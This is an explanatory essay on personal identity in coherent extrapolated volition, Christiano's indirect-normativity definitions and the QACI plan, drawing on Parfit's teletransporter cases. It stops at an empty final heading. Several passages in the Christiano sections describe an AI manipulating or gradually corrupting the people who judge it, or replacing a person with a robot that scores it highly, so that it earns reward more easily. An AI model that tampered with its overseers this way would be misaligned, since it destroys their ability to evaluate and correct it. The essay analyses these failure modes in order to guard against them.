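# Personal identity in coherent extrapolated volition and simulated-person proposals

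## The question: continuing a person or replacing them

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposal about what people should build a very powerful AI to do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argued that such an AI should work out what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster and had more of the character they wish they had. It should then act on that, rather than take orders literally or follow a moral code devised by its programmers. Related proposals hand the decision to a simulated person, meaning a computer model detailed enough to reason and decide as a particular human would. Both kinds of proposal give a version of a person a say in what happens because that version is supposed to be, in some sense, the same person. Philosophers of personal identity, who ask what makes someone now and someone later the same individual,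 have long worked on very similar puzzles, mostly about brain transplants and copying machines rather than AI.

Yudkowsky introduces the idea of volition with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is in box B. A helper who knows this has several options, from telling Fred to quietly moving the diamond, but just handing him box A does not look like help. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and uses "volition" for what Fred would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was, which is box B.

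A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want after specified improvements in knowledge, thought and character. To find it, one applies those improvements to a model of the person's mind and works out how it would choose. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work, gives an everyday example. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring the lemonade because you have imagined your friend knowing what you know about the refrigerator. The example raises no obvious question about who the imagined friend is.

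With a harder request the question is difficult to avoid. Suppose that Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and that someone wants his view on how to write the code of a benevolent one. One more fact will not be enough. He needs whole disciplines, new skills, answers to moral questions that he cannot yet pose, and perhaps a better brain. Yudkowsky reckons that even a successful crash course would take years, that Fred's life could branch in ways that led him to write quite different AIs, and that he would have given up many of his people's beliefs by the end. "Would today's Fred recognize any of those future Freds", he asks, and does not answer. (He does add that today's Fred already has wishes that bear on the matter. Fred would not want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, even if he has never heard of either.)

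Yudkowsky calls the gap "distance", which is roughly how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is today. Distance does not measure how far the improved Fred has stopped being Fred. Yudkowsky describes his younger self as so distant that he sometimes cannot guess what he was thinking, but he is plainly still writing about himself. Fred might also easily understand the wishes of a like-minded stranger, who would still be a different person.

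### Being the same and being alike

Derek Parfit's *The Unimportance of Identity* uses billiard balls to distinguish two meanings of "same". Two white balls can be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, because they are two balls. If one is painted red, it is still numerically the same ball, though no longer qualitatively the same as before. Philosophers who ask whether someone has survived are asking about numerical identity.

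People constantly mix the two in ordinary speech. Parfit points out that when people say a woman is not the same person since her accident, they mean that the same woman has changed in character. A man may likewise believe that marriage will make him a different person, but he would still exist after the wedding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, people who ask what sort of person someone has become already assume that she still exists. So Fred's relatives may be right to complain that education has made him a different man, but they are not denying that he is Fred.

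The opposite mistake matters more with computer models. Parfit imagines a Teletransporter that destroys his body on Earth while recording the state of every cell. It sends the record to Mars, where a second machine builds a perfect copy out of new matter. The man who wakes on Mars seems to remember Parfit's life and is like him in every way. Some people regard this as fast travel, while others think that Parfit has died and that a "mere Replica" has woken up. Both groups agree about the likeness, so a better copy would not settle their disagreement.

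Yudkowsky's question about recognition is a weak test for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes evidence that someone is you from what it takes to be you. A court may rightly convict someone on fingerprints, even though a person could survive losing all his fingers and somebody else could have matching prints. Recognition is also only evidence. Today's Fred might not recognise a man he will become, just as a boy of six might not recognise himself at sixty, yet he would immediately recognise a perfect replica. The replica's own belief that it is Fred proves nothing either, since, as Parfit observes, any mere Replica would believe that it was the original.

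Even if it were settled that the man on Mars is not Parfit, whether that would be bad for Parfit is a separate question. Philosophers call it the question of what matters in survival, meaning whatever makes it rational to care about a future being as one cares about oneself. In a test case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surgeons are about to put your brain into another man's head, and the person who wakes up will be in terrible pain unless one of you pays a large sum beforehand. If you are both entirely selfish, who has a reason to pay? The obvious reply is that it depends on which of you will wake up, so identity is what matters. Parfit defends a rival reply, that it depends on whose memories, preferences and other mental features that person will inherit. On this view, you would have a selfish reason to pay if the person inherited yours, even if that person were, strictly,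 somebody else.

The questions "Is it me?" and "Does it have what matters in my survival?" therefore need separate answers until someone shows that their answers always match. A continuer, as used here, is a later being that carries on a person's existence or what matters in it. A replacement takes a person's place, or speaks in their name, without being their continuer. Two judges could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is a continuer, if one thinks that only identity matters and the other does not. Many models are neither continuers nor replacements, because they don't take anyone's place or speak in anyone's name.

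A process can be called an extrapolation of a person's volition even if it replaces that person. Yudkowsky notes that he could apply the term "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that pictures Fred replaced with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves, though he thinks Fred would object. More plausible models represent Fred better than the plant does, but a good likeness alone does not make a model a continuation of him.

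### Four jobs for a model

How much this matters depends on what people want the model for. A supermarket, for example, might forecast what a customer will order. Yudkowsky gives a similar example in which you might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or have a 30 per cent chance of wanting one. The supermarket's forecast is good if it matches what the customer goes on to buy, and checking that requires a living customer who is separate from the forecast. Even a perfect forecaster would not be the customer, just as her husband may predict her orders nearly as well without being her.

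An adviser has to see what a person would think on reflection as well as what they will probably do. A friend of twenty years who tells you that you will regret taking a job may know this better than you do. You need her to be right about you and to leave you free to ignore her. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* treats extrapolation in much this way. If a trustworthy and sufficiently intelligent AI reports that after long thought you would not want to eat cows, you have learned something about whether it is right to eat them. The article compares this to a superintelligence reporting how many grains of sand your brain would count on a beach if it had the knowledge and the speed, which would tell you something about the beach. One can doubt that facts about right and wrong are much like facts about a beach. But even this ambitious view requires the model to be accurate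 about you, not to be you.

People disagree about whether someone who decides for a person must also be that person's continuer. When an unconscious patient needs an operation, doctors ask his wife to decide, which suggests that a proxy can be a different person and needs only knowledge and good faith. Whether this is enough depends on where her authority comes from. Perhaps she is only reporting what he would have chosen, in which case a model that knew him better would be a better proxy without being his continuer. Or perhaps some choices about his body are his alone. Then a model's choice could count as his own consent only if the model were, in the relevant sense, him. Advance directives, the instructions people write for their own later care, raise the same difficulty without any machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* includes them among the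 practical concerns to which personal identity is relevant. A directive seems to bind because the patient is the person who signed it. If illness has changed him so much that people doubt this, they may also doubt that the directive should settle his treatment.

Yudkowsky's reasons for caution have little to do with identity. He writes that a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Humans, he thinks, extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for those people's own good. He allows exceptions, such as parents with children, and thinks a powerful AI calls for different precautions. These objections would not apply to an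 honest and accurate politician, but that politician would be no closer to being Fred. The hospital case gives Yudkowsky's approach some support, because people do legitimately decide for one another without being one another's continuers. The stronger claim, that the model's decision is the patient's decision, does require a continuer. Anyone who uses that claim to overrule a protest needs an argument about identity.

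In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) changes the Teletransporter story so that the scanner does not destroy his brain and body, and he can talk to his Replica. While they are talking, he learns that he is about to die. The Replica tells him not to worry, because it will look after his children and write the book he has planned. Friends and relatives may never find out that the Replica has taken his place.

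Any competent person could provide some of what the Replica offers. A guardian can raise the children and a colleague can write the book. They would satisfy what Parfit calls derivative concern, the wish to stay active partly because we have ambitions to achieve and people to protect. He distinguishes this from direct concern, such as the dread of pain and death. The Replica claims to answer direct concern too, by saying that Parfit need not mind dying because his life will go on. A guardian could not sensibly say this. It is true of the Replica only if the Replica is a continuer, meaning that it carries on Parfit's existence or what matters in it.

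Parfit describes two views of the offer. On the first, a person's survival consists only in certain physical and psychological connections, and the psychological ones are what it is rational to care about, so the offer is about as good as ordinary survival. On the second, which he calls more natural, it is nearly as bad as ordinary death, with the Replica as some consolation. Parfit accepts the first view but admits he finds it hard to believe. He also imagines that he had earlier committed a crime and that a judge gives the Replica a life sentence for it. The Replica protests that it did not exist at the time. Parfit thinks most of us would side with the Replica, but a successor that claims the original's children and book as its own needs to explain why it should not also accept the original's punishment.

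Of the four jobs, only succession plainly needs a continuer. Mistakes would also be hardest to correct in succession. A bad forecast can be detected when the person next places an order, and a person can ignore a friend's bad advice, but the person with most reason to object to a false successor is dead and cannot do so.

### What Yudkowsky claims for the extrapolated self

Yudkowsky offers extrapolation as a guide to action. He writes that the purpose of CEV as a starting point is "to ask what solution we want." He wants to extrapolate the volition of a whole population, and he warns that the result may not match the best decision of any individual in it. These people go on living while the AI acts, and he hopes the AI will give humanity a breathing space in which to grow up. He never claims that the AI's model of a person is that person, and it would be strange if he meant it to be, because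 he also hopes that the AI can predict people without its simulations becoming people.

Yudkowsky does sometimes write as if the extrapolated self were the person's own future self, using phrases such as "future selves" and "future Freds". When someone asks what happens if a person disagrees with the CEV, he calls it silly to argue with your own extrapolated volition, because you would be opposing the place where you would otherwise have gone. Yet in the same answer he denies that a CEV has any moral authority and says that he has no obligation to move his opinions towards it: "I need to make my own decisions". The two remarks are consistent if the extrapolated self is someone he would have become in circumstances that may never arise. Such a self can be well worth consulting, but justifying putting it in the person's place would take a further argument, which Yudkowsky does not give.

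### What a judge has to ask

A judge should first find out what the model is for, since a model used only for forecasting can fail every test of identity and still forecast just as well. If someone claims that the model is the person, or the person's successor, there are six questions to answer. Their order matters because an early answer can make later questions irrelevant. For example, if the only thing running is a table of statistics, there is nobody whose identity could be in doubt. The same questions apply to the language models that people now build to imitate particular individuals.

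1. What does the computer actually run: a statistical summary of the person, a description of what they would choose, or a simulation of their mind at work?
2. Does whatever it runs contain a person at all?
3. If it does, which criteria of personal identity does that person meet, and do those criteria capture what matters in survival?
4. Was the route from the original to the model gradual, through stages that really occurred and that the changing mind could make sense of, or did somebody infer the end point and build it directly?
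5. Are there other candidates, such as a second copy or the original, still alive? One person cannot be numerically identical with two.
6. Where the model's values differ from the original's, did the person grow into the new ones, or did someone else's values take the place of the old?

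## What each proposal would run

A designer can give an AI the goal of doing what someone would want after a century of thought, and no computer ever has to simulate that century. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog essay, compares one goal of this kind to the number of primes below an astronomically large number. That number is exactly defined, and although nobody will ever finish counting the primes, we can still know some things about it, such as that it is more than a million. Similarly, an AI might estimate what a person would end up wanting without simulating their thinking.

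Anyone judging a proposal has to look at both the process its designers describe and what the computer does to estimate the result. The designers may describe a man aging fifty years while the computer does something closer to an opinion poll.

The three proposals below specify the person in different ways. CEV starts from models of everybody's minds. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines one human mind mathematically and lets it deliberate. The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), proposed by the AI alignment researcher Tamsin Leake, relies on what a real person would have written on a particular day if her computer had shown her a different file. For each proposal, the judge needs to know what data about the person goes in, what the AI computes, what comes out and whether the original person lives on. The judge also needs to know whether the intermediate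 stages, the states of mind between the present person and the extrapolated self, are realised (they actually occur) or hypothetical (somebody only infers them).

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's AI would begin with what it knows about each person, which might be a complete readout of the brain or only an approximate model of the mind. It would add other facts, such as which box holds Fred's diamond. A procedure he calls "the dynamic" would turn all this into an estimate of what the person would want. He doesn't explain how the procedure works, but he describes four changes it should make.

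"Knew more" is the simplest, and covers Fred learning about box B. To explain "thought faster", Yudkowsky supposes that you plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, you would see and prefer a neater way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. He also uses the phrase to cover thinking better as well as longer, with extra neurons if necessary. Knowing more can include knowing more about oneself. The wiki article *normative extrapolated volition* imagines somebody who wants green shoes outlawed and believes that the motive is pure goodness of heart. A printout of this person's emotions would reveal a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and the person might drop the campaign after seeing it.

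"Were more the people we wished we were" goes further, because it changes motives. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has made up this justification. But Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. He hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody, and the AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will deepen even after he stops believing in such beings. When the AI reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, as Fred himself wishes, the modeled Fred is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

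The last clause, "had grown up farther together", requires the AI to model how people influence one another. Yudkowsky does not want it to extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. A perfect scan of Fred's brain would therefore not be enough to work out his extrapolated self, because his later opinions depend partly on what his neighbours come to think, and theirs depend partly on his.

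Fred's wishes also help determine which of his desires count. Before working out what his volition is, the AI works out whether he would want a given desire included in it.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want a banana if you got one, but would complain if you didn't. Distance depends on how hard the wish would be to explain and how firm the steps leading to it were.

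Yudkowsky grades the distance between a person's actual decision and their extrapolated wish as short, medium or long. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

Fred's change of heart about Steve counts as medium. Yudkowsky suspects, though, that people who routinely modified their own minds would call it short. If so, two people could undergo the same change of mind and get different grades, because one of them lives among people who are used to such changes. That is another reason not to read distance as a measure of how much of Fred is left. (Yudkowsky calls all three measures ad hoc and expects to replace them with something better.)

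The extrapolation also has to proceed in order, because it would be circular to ask what you would count as wisdom if you were wiser. The AI can instead ask what you would count as wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then put the question to that improved version of you, recording the growing distance from your current self. Yudkowsky compares this to climbing a mountain "from the foothills of your current self". Each step starts from the self that the last one produced. This resembles ordinary growth, except that nobody has to live through the steps.

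### What the AI would actually calculate

At the end of his essay, Yudkowsky addresses how anyone could extrapolate what people would think. He describes an ideal in which one inserts new knowledge into a person's mind, has the person think for a year, or sees what the person's opinions would be after fifty years of growing up. This is the closest the essay comes to describing the intermediate stages. The AI is supposed to approximate the result of such changes without making them to anyone.

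Yudkowsky thinks that very rough models of individuals, built from very little information, might be enough to predict some of the extrapolation's results, such as 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with some proposition. Much of the fine detail about individuals might only add to the spread, or never agree with the rest of humanity closely enough to matter. If rough models were enough, no fifty-years-older Fred would appear in the calculation. But Yudkowsky also writes that the extrapolation might be extremely detailed anyway, and that he would enjoy knowing it had taken his own choices into account. He would like to avoid simulations so detailed that they become people, and he accepts that this may limit how well the AI can predict any one individual. The stages are hypothetical by design, but the essay does not specify how much of any person the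 computer would represent.

The AI then looks for wishes that many extrapolated people share, rather than acting on extrapolated Fred's alone, and weighs them by strength and clarity as well as by number. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky considered giving each person an AI that follows only their own volition, but rejected this as a starting point. He argues that a collective process could later turn itself into an individual one, but separate individual processes would have no way to rewrite the rules between them.

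The extrapolation mainly produces a decision about what to run next, which could be a different AI, a legislative procedure, a constitution, or nothing. If people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, an AI early in its development should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down in an orderly way, rather than guess.

### Why distant selves may veto but seldom command

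Extrapolating far enough could produce a self too alien for the present person to understand. Yudkowsky supposes an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason that we can grasp. That may not justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Distance (how hard the extrapolated self is to understand) and spread (how uncertain the extrapolation is) should weaken instructions to act much faster than they weaken prohibitions.

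His argument is about how much of the future each kind of instruction closes off. Ruling out one narrow set of futures leaves nearly all the others open, while steering humanity into one narrow set closes nearly all the others. The AI should therefore require more agreement, and less distant advisers, before it tries to steer. The rule is sensible even if the distant self is not a continuer of anyone. A well-informed stranger's warning can be worth heeding even when the stranger's positive plans are not.

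However, Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rule within two days of writing it down, and left both versions in the essay. In the second version, he treats the rules about agreement and influence as features of a pleasant world that people might later choose to live in. The first program might include them only if they did not make it too hard to rewrite a flawed starting design. Long-distance vetoes appear again in his later answers, so he had not dropped the idea.

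Yudkowsky hopes that the extrapolation will gradually become unnecessary. A person's present decision already carries some weight in their volition, though the extrapolation may override it if their future self would predictably be horrified. As people learn more and grow wiser, their decisions should come closer to those they would have made on reflection, and eventually their direct vote could decide the outcome.

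CEV involves two histories of the same person. The AI estimates how Fred would learn and mature, while the actual Fred gets older, has real conversations and may end up with a vote. The two Freds may disagree, especially since the AI's actions will have changed the world in which the real Fred grows up. If they do, only the real Fred will have reached his view by living through the stages in between.

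Researchers writing in 2026 still treat the 2004 essay as the statement of CEV. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV makes everything depend on what humanity would want, so using it "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem". It recommends that designers first insist on accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, and argues that they can check accuracy and competence against the world today. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. Yudkowsky had allowed for this, since he counts "humanity doesn't want anything coherent" as a possible result. The objection about checking is harder to answer, because nobody can observe what a hypothetical person would think in fifty years' time.

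### A mathematically defined human

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a method of finding out what is good instead of a list of good things. CEV is one example. Christiano wanted a version precise enough to state as a definition. He did not think his version adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was not obvious that an AI pursuing it without added caveats or restrictions would bring about something terrible. As far as he knew, this was not true of any earlier precisely specified goal.

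*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* outlines the proposal. The designers make a mathematical model of a single human brain and specify an environment in which it will spend centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The modelled person comes up with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and this becomes the AI's goal. The imagined environment includes a computer with practically unlimited power to help the person.

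The person could also return a single number, an evaluation that the AI tries to maximize. The definition fixes this number, but the person would have enough computing power to work out what the AI does in the real world and could base the evaluation on it. An AI that understood this would have a reason to act in ways the person would rate highly.

The AI could also gain by nudging the modelled person towards standards that are easy to meet, if that person listened to the AI or let predictions about it influence which standards to adopt. The obvious precaution is to give the AI no way to influence the deliberation, at least until the people deliberating understand enough to allow it safely.

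The intermediate stages here are more definite than Yudkowsky's fifty years. The brain model and the environment mathematically determine what the person would be thinking at any point in the third century, but those thoughts need not ever occur. The AI can reason about the likely outcome, and can learn much by watching living people or asking them questions. But the definition also allows the AI to run the whole deliberation, and an AI that wanted a very precise answer might use enormous resources to do so. The stages would then occur, at least as computations. Of two AIs with the same goal, one could run the centuries of thought and the other could not, so a judge would have to examine the AI as well as its goal.

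The definition also leaves many choices to the designers. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* lists whose brain to model, what period of life to start from, what environment to simulate and how long to run the simulation. Its best example is hunger. The author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, so perhaps a good model should leave hunger out. But the ability to suffer, especially from hunger, seems to be part of what makes people care about others, so perhaps it should stay in. Or the model could feel hunger but make decisions only after eating.

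The essay objects that engineering choices like this one implicitly settle ethical questions. They also affect whether the model still represents the person whose brain the designers started with. Even if the brain model is perfect at first, three hundred years without hunger, the lack of a real body and the ability to calculate almost anything will do a great deal to shape whoever delivers the verdict.

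The scheme needs only a brain record from the original person. That person may live for decades afterwards, but nothing they say in that time can change what the definition picks out.

### Christiano's move to real people

Christiano later proposed having real people deliberate instead of hypothetical ones. In this version, the AI keeps people safe, lets them deliberate and mature however they like, and keeps as many options open for them as it can. When they work out what they want, the AI does it. He was mainly worried that an AI might be unable to reason well about something as abstract as the 2012 definition, and that hypothetical people in a situation unlike anyone's real life might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

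The move brings back a danger that the isolated deliberator had avoided. If the AI's goal is whatever real people end up wanting, it can do well by tampering with them until they want something easy. Christiano's suggested remedy is close to a test for replacement. Over each short period, say an hour, the AI considers how the person would feel about who they actually became. How much of what they value did they lose by being replaced with that person? The answer runs from 0 per cent, for a perfect continuation, to 100 per cent, when everything has gone. Much later, when people have become wise enough to judge the AI properly, they also give a final score. If F is that final score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and L1, L2 and so on are the hourly losses as fractions, the AI's utility is

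F × (1 − L1) × (1 − L2) × … × (1 − Ln).

Multiplying the AI's hourly scores, rather than averaging them, matters if the AI kills someone and replaces them with a robot that gives it full marks from then on. The hour in which the person died would barely lower an average taken over millions of good hours. But that hour scores zero, so the product is zero whatever scores the robot gives.

The formula also heavily penalizes slow change. If a person regrets one part in a hundred thousand of each hour's change, the product falls by about 8 per cent after a year and by nearly 99 per cent after fifty years, although no hour was worse than any other. Christiano expects most of the hourly losses to be exceptionally small, but they would have to be far smaller than this for ordinary growing up to score well. He offered the formula as a starting point and thought it had many problems.

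The opposite worry is that the AI might gradually corrupt the judge through changes too subtle for anyone to notice in a given hour. Christiano replied that tampering on that scale should show up as a large loss in the hourly checks. He granted that this works only if whoever does the checking understands as much about the situation as the AI does, and he regarded meeting that condition as the main part of the safety problem. The checks would also have to catch a series of changes that the person would approve one by one but reject as a whole.

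In a further variant, the AI considers many possible futures and asks how the people living in each would judge it. Christiano would like those people to be indistinguishable from the ones who will really exist, so that none of them thinks they are part of a calculation. But they have a stake in the result, unlike the 2012 person, who only has to be right about what is good. People who discovered that something in their past had gone badly wrong might keep quiet about it, because if they complained, the AI would choose a different course and they would never exist. Christiano saw no clear way around this.

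This is the only version discussed here that leaves most of the deliberation to the original people. They may use computers and may choose to hand some questions to a simulation, but the stages between them and their wiser selves actually occur in the future the AI brings about.

### Question-answer counterfactual intervals

QACI returns to a hypothetical, but a much smaller one: what a real person, during a real stretch of time, would have done if one thing had been different. The plan contains no brain model or imaginary room. *the qaci alignment plan table of contents*, an index of posts about the plan, lists some under "long reflection / CEV", so its supporters see it as a way of carrying out the same general idea.

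In Leake's illustration the person is Cindy, who knows how the scheme works. Her computer generates a file of about a gigabyte of random data, called the question. Cindy then has a fixed period, perhaps a day, to think and write a second file, called the answer. The main part of the AI starts running only after that. Its goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question had contained something else, such as a request for a good goal to give the AI.

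The AI uses the two files like map co-ordinates, to locate Cindy. A gigabyte of random data is so unlikely to occur twice by chance that "the place where this file appears" should pick out one desk on one day. The files contain almost no information about Cindy's opinions or character, so the AI has to learn about those from the rest of the world. In Leake's story, it eventually scans her brain.

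Leake and Persson state this mathematically in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*. They consider every universe that a computer program could describe, and give more weight to simpler ones. Within each universe they look for two further files, one from before the question and one from after it, which might hold the AI's own code, a full explanation of the plan and a copy of Wikipedia. These files help establish which universe the AI is in and where in that universe it is. The question file must lie in the past of the later file.

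Next, Leake and Persson need to swap the question for another. They use one program to split the state of the world into the question file and everything else, and a second program to put the two parts back together. If you give the second program a different file of the same length, with the same "everything else", you get a world that matches the real one except for what is on Cindy's computer. Many pairs of programs could do this, some in perverse ways, so Leake and Persson favour programs that are simple and quick, and altered worlds that share as much of their past as possible with the real one. They then look in the altered world's future for an answer file with a special signature, which must take too much computation for the AI to produce itself.

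The answer has to be a piece of mathematics. In Leake's story, it specifies a utility function, but Leake and Persson warn that the story is not entirely up to date. In their later version, the answer instead gives a score to each action the AI could take, and the AI picks one it expects to score well.

### How the intervals are chained

A day is not long enough to decide what a superintelligent AI should do, but Cindy can get more time by writing an answer that refers to another interval. Suppose the altered question asks her for a good goal, and by evening she has only a few pages of notes. She can answer, in effect, "use whatever I would have written if the question file had contained these notes". The AI then has to work out what would happen in a second interval, in which Cindy finds the notes on her screen, spends the day improving them and passes them on. This continues until some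 Cindy writes a final answer. She can also ask for several lines of work at once, such as fifty series of intervals with different prompts and one more to read the results.

In QACI, every interval begins on the same day with the same Cindy, who remembers nothing of the earlier intervals and knows about them only from the file. After a thousand intervals, a thousand Cindys have each thought for one day, and the notes in the file are much better. Nearly all the growth happens in the file, whereas Yudkowsky's Fred changes in character as he learns, and Christiano's person presumably does too after a few centuries.

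This has some appeal if the worry is that long deliberation will turn a person into somebody else, because no Cindy in the chain gets more than a day away from the original. But the last Cindy may rely on notes that she has no time to check, with conclusions that would have taken her years to reach. She would have to trust the earlier Cindys much as she would trust colleagues. A gigabyte gives them enough space, since it holds about a billion letters, and Cindy can use some of it for software that helps her successors find their way around the notes.

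Errors could also build up. Critics of the plan pointed out that over millions of intervals, one Cindy will be hit by a truck on a walk, and another will spill coffee on the keyboard and send the AI gibberish. Leake proposes asking a thousand Cindys slightly different questions at each step and discarding the garbled replies. A persuasive but wrong idea could still spread through the notes from one day to the next. Leake admitted having no real answer to this, but thought it unlikely enough for the plan to be worth pursuing.

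Cindy knows the scheme, so she can also tell which situation she is in. In the real interval, her screen shows random noise. If she sees a sensible message, she can infer that she is in one of the altered worlds and that the AI's goal may depend on what she types. This knowledge makes her answer useful, whereas Christiano wanted to spare his later deliberators from having it.

The AI decides what the computer does with all this. It might simulate Cindy's day in high detail or roughly guess what she would write, depending on how much accuracy it needs and its resources allow. If it only guesses, the chained days remain purely hypothetical. Detailed simulations might make those days occur in some sense, and would raise the question of whether anyone lived through them.

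The real Cindy gets up from her desk and carries on with her life, if the AI lets her. The AI may not know its goal for some time, and sceptics asked why it should be careful in the meantime. Leake thinks it could guess early on that Cindy's goal, whatever it was, would count heavily against causing damage. If it guessed wrongly, she could do nothing about it. The goal depends on an interval that is already over, so the AI cannot manipulate her into wanting something easier, but she also cannot correct the goal by changing her mind. Leake regards fixing the goal in this way as an advantage. Under CEV, by contrast, the living Fred might one day outvote his extrapolation.

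In *Orthogonal*, Leake announced a non-profit research organisation with the same name and called QACI its foremost agenda "for the moment". She expected significant progress within months or years.

### The proposals compared

None of these schemes requires the original person to die or step aside, so none requires the model to be that person's successor. They differ more on whether the original person keeps any influence. Christiano's later version has its own column in the table because it differs from his 2012 definition on most of the questions.

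| | CEV | Christiano's 2012 definition | Christiano's later version | QACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data about the person goes in? | A brain readout or an approximate model of the mind, for everyone | A mathematical model of one brain | Whatever the AI learns from living people, including how they would judge each hour's change | Files that locate one person on one day; the AI must find out the rest |
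| What does the AI compute? | An estimate of what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and grew up together | An estimate of what the modelled person would conclude after centuries | Predictions of how people will judge who they become and what the AI has done | An estimate of what the person would have written in reply to other questions |
| What comes out? | Widely shared wishes, mainly about what to run next | A utility function or a single evaluation | A final score, reduced by every loss along the way | A score for each action open to the AI |
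| Are the intermediate stages realised? | No, though the real people go on growing separately | Only if the AI runs the whole deliberation | Yes, in the future that the AI brings about | No, unless the AI simulates the days in detail; even then each starts from the same Cindy |
| Does the original live on? | Yes, and may eventually vote directly | Nothing prevents it, but the original has no further say | Yes, and does the deliberating | Yes, if the AI is careful, but with no further say |

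## Whether the model contains a person

On most psychological views of identity, a later being continues Fred if its memories, intentions and beliefs are linked in the right way to his. A table of probabilities for what Fred will buy tomorrow is based on his habits, but it has no memories or intentions to link to his, so it cannot continue him, however gradually anyone arrived at it. A judge therefore needs to know whether the computer is running a person before applying any criterion of identity.

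Finding a person in the model would not show that the person is Fred. In his December 2008 blog post *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky wrote that a highly detailed model of him might not be him but would still think it was Eliezer Yudkowsky, much as Parfit's Replica thinks it is Parfit.

Writers on this subject use several terms for what they are looking for in a model. "Sentient" means able to feel, while "sapient" usually means intelligent. Phil Goetz, commenting on an Arbital article, complained that it switched between the two. He pointed out that sentience covers at least all mammals, and that if intelligence were enough for moral standing, building any intelligent AI would raise the same worry. A judge concerned with identity is looking for something with memories and intentions of its own. Minimal feeling, like a mouse's, would not supply these, though it might be enough for questions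 of harm. Most of the research is about consciousness, and it bears on personhood if something with no experiences cannot be a person. That assumption is common, but someone who defines memory and intention purely by their function could reject it.

### From forecast to emulation

Arbital's *Mindcrime* uses the example of an airplane to explain why, as predictions get finer, the computations behind them start to look like a detailed simulation. A very rough model of an airplane might contain only its approximate shape, its mass and the power of its engines, but engineers need a model that follows the air over the wings and the forces on the fan blades. Models of people can become more detailed in the same way.

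The roughest kind of model is a statistical forecast, such as an estimate of the share of people like Fred who change their minds after hearing a certain argument. It can be accurate without representing how Fred makes decisions.

A more detailed model would represent the decision process in the abstract. Yudkowsky described CEV in roughly these terms in 2013. Suppose someone is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. The AI's model separates what this person wants from what they believe, replaces the false belief with the AI's own knowledge, and runs the decision again. The result is now a choice to drink water. The model has to represent a preference for water, but it may not need to contain anything that feels thirst.

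A brain emulation, at the far end, is a computer model that reproduces the workings of Fred's brain closely enough to think whatever he would think.

*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) explains that computational functionalists see the mind as something like software running on the brain's hardware, with consciousness arising wherever the right kinds of computation occur. They would say the forecast contains no person, because it has hardly any of Fred's mental organisation, but would accept a good enough emulation as conscious. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) take this position in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, although they offer all their propositions very tentatively. Functionalists can still disagree about the abstract decision model, because they disagree about which computations are the right kind. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026)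 attributes such disagreements to theories of consciousness describing what the brain does at different levels. A model that kept Fred's reasoning but left out his neurons might count as conscious under one theory but not under another.

Biological naturalists think that consciousness occurs only in the right kind of biological system. On the strict version, computer chips will never produce it, so the emulation would be no more conscious than the forecast. The neuroscientist Anil Seth's version is less absolute. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Seth holds that capacities such as self-reflection serve survival, and that artificial consciousness would become more likely in systems that were more lifelike and developed on their own. An emulated Fred in a data centre could reproduce Fred's fear of starving without being able to starve.

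Fred cannot settle the dispute by introspection. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) cites the philosopher Ned Block's argument that introspection alone cannot reveal whether consciousness depends on the brain's biological material or on its computations. Asking the emulation would not help either, because a faithful emulation would reproduce whatever makes Fred say he is conscious, and so would say the same of itself whichever side was right.

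An efficient AI might model Fred abstractly, using probabilities spread over many possible Freds without ever representing one exact Fred. Yudkowsky argues that an element marked "abstract" is still part of a running system, and that the system as a whole may be sentient. Calling a model abstract is therefore not enough to establish that it contains no person, though his argument doesn't show that abstract models are people.

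### Extrapolation without sentient simulations

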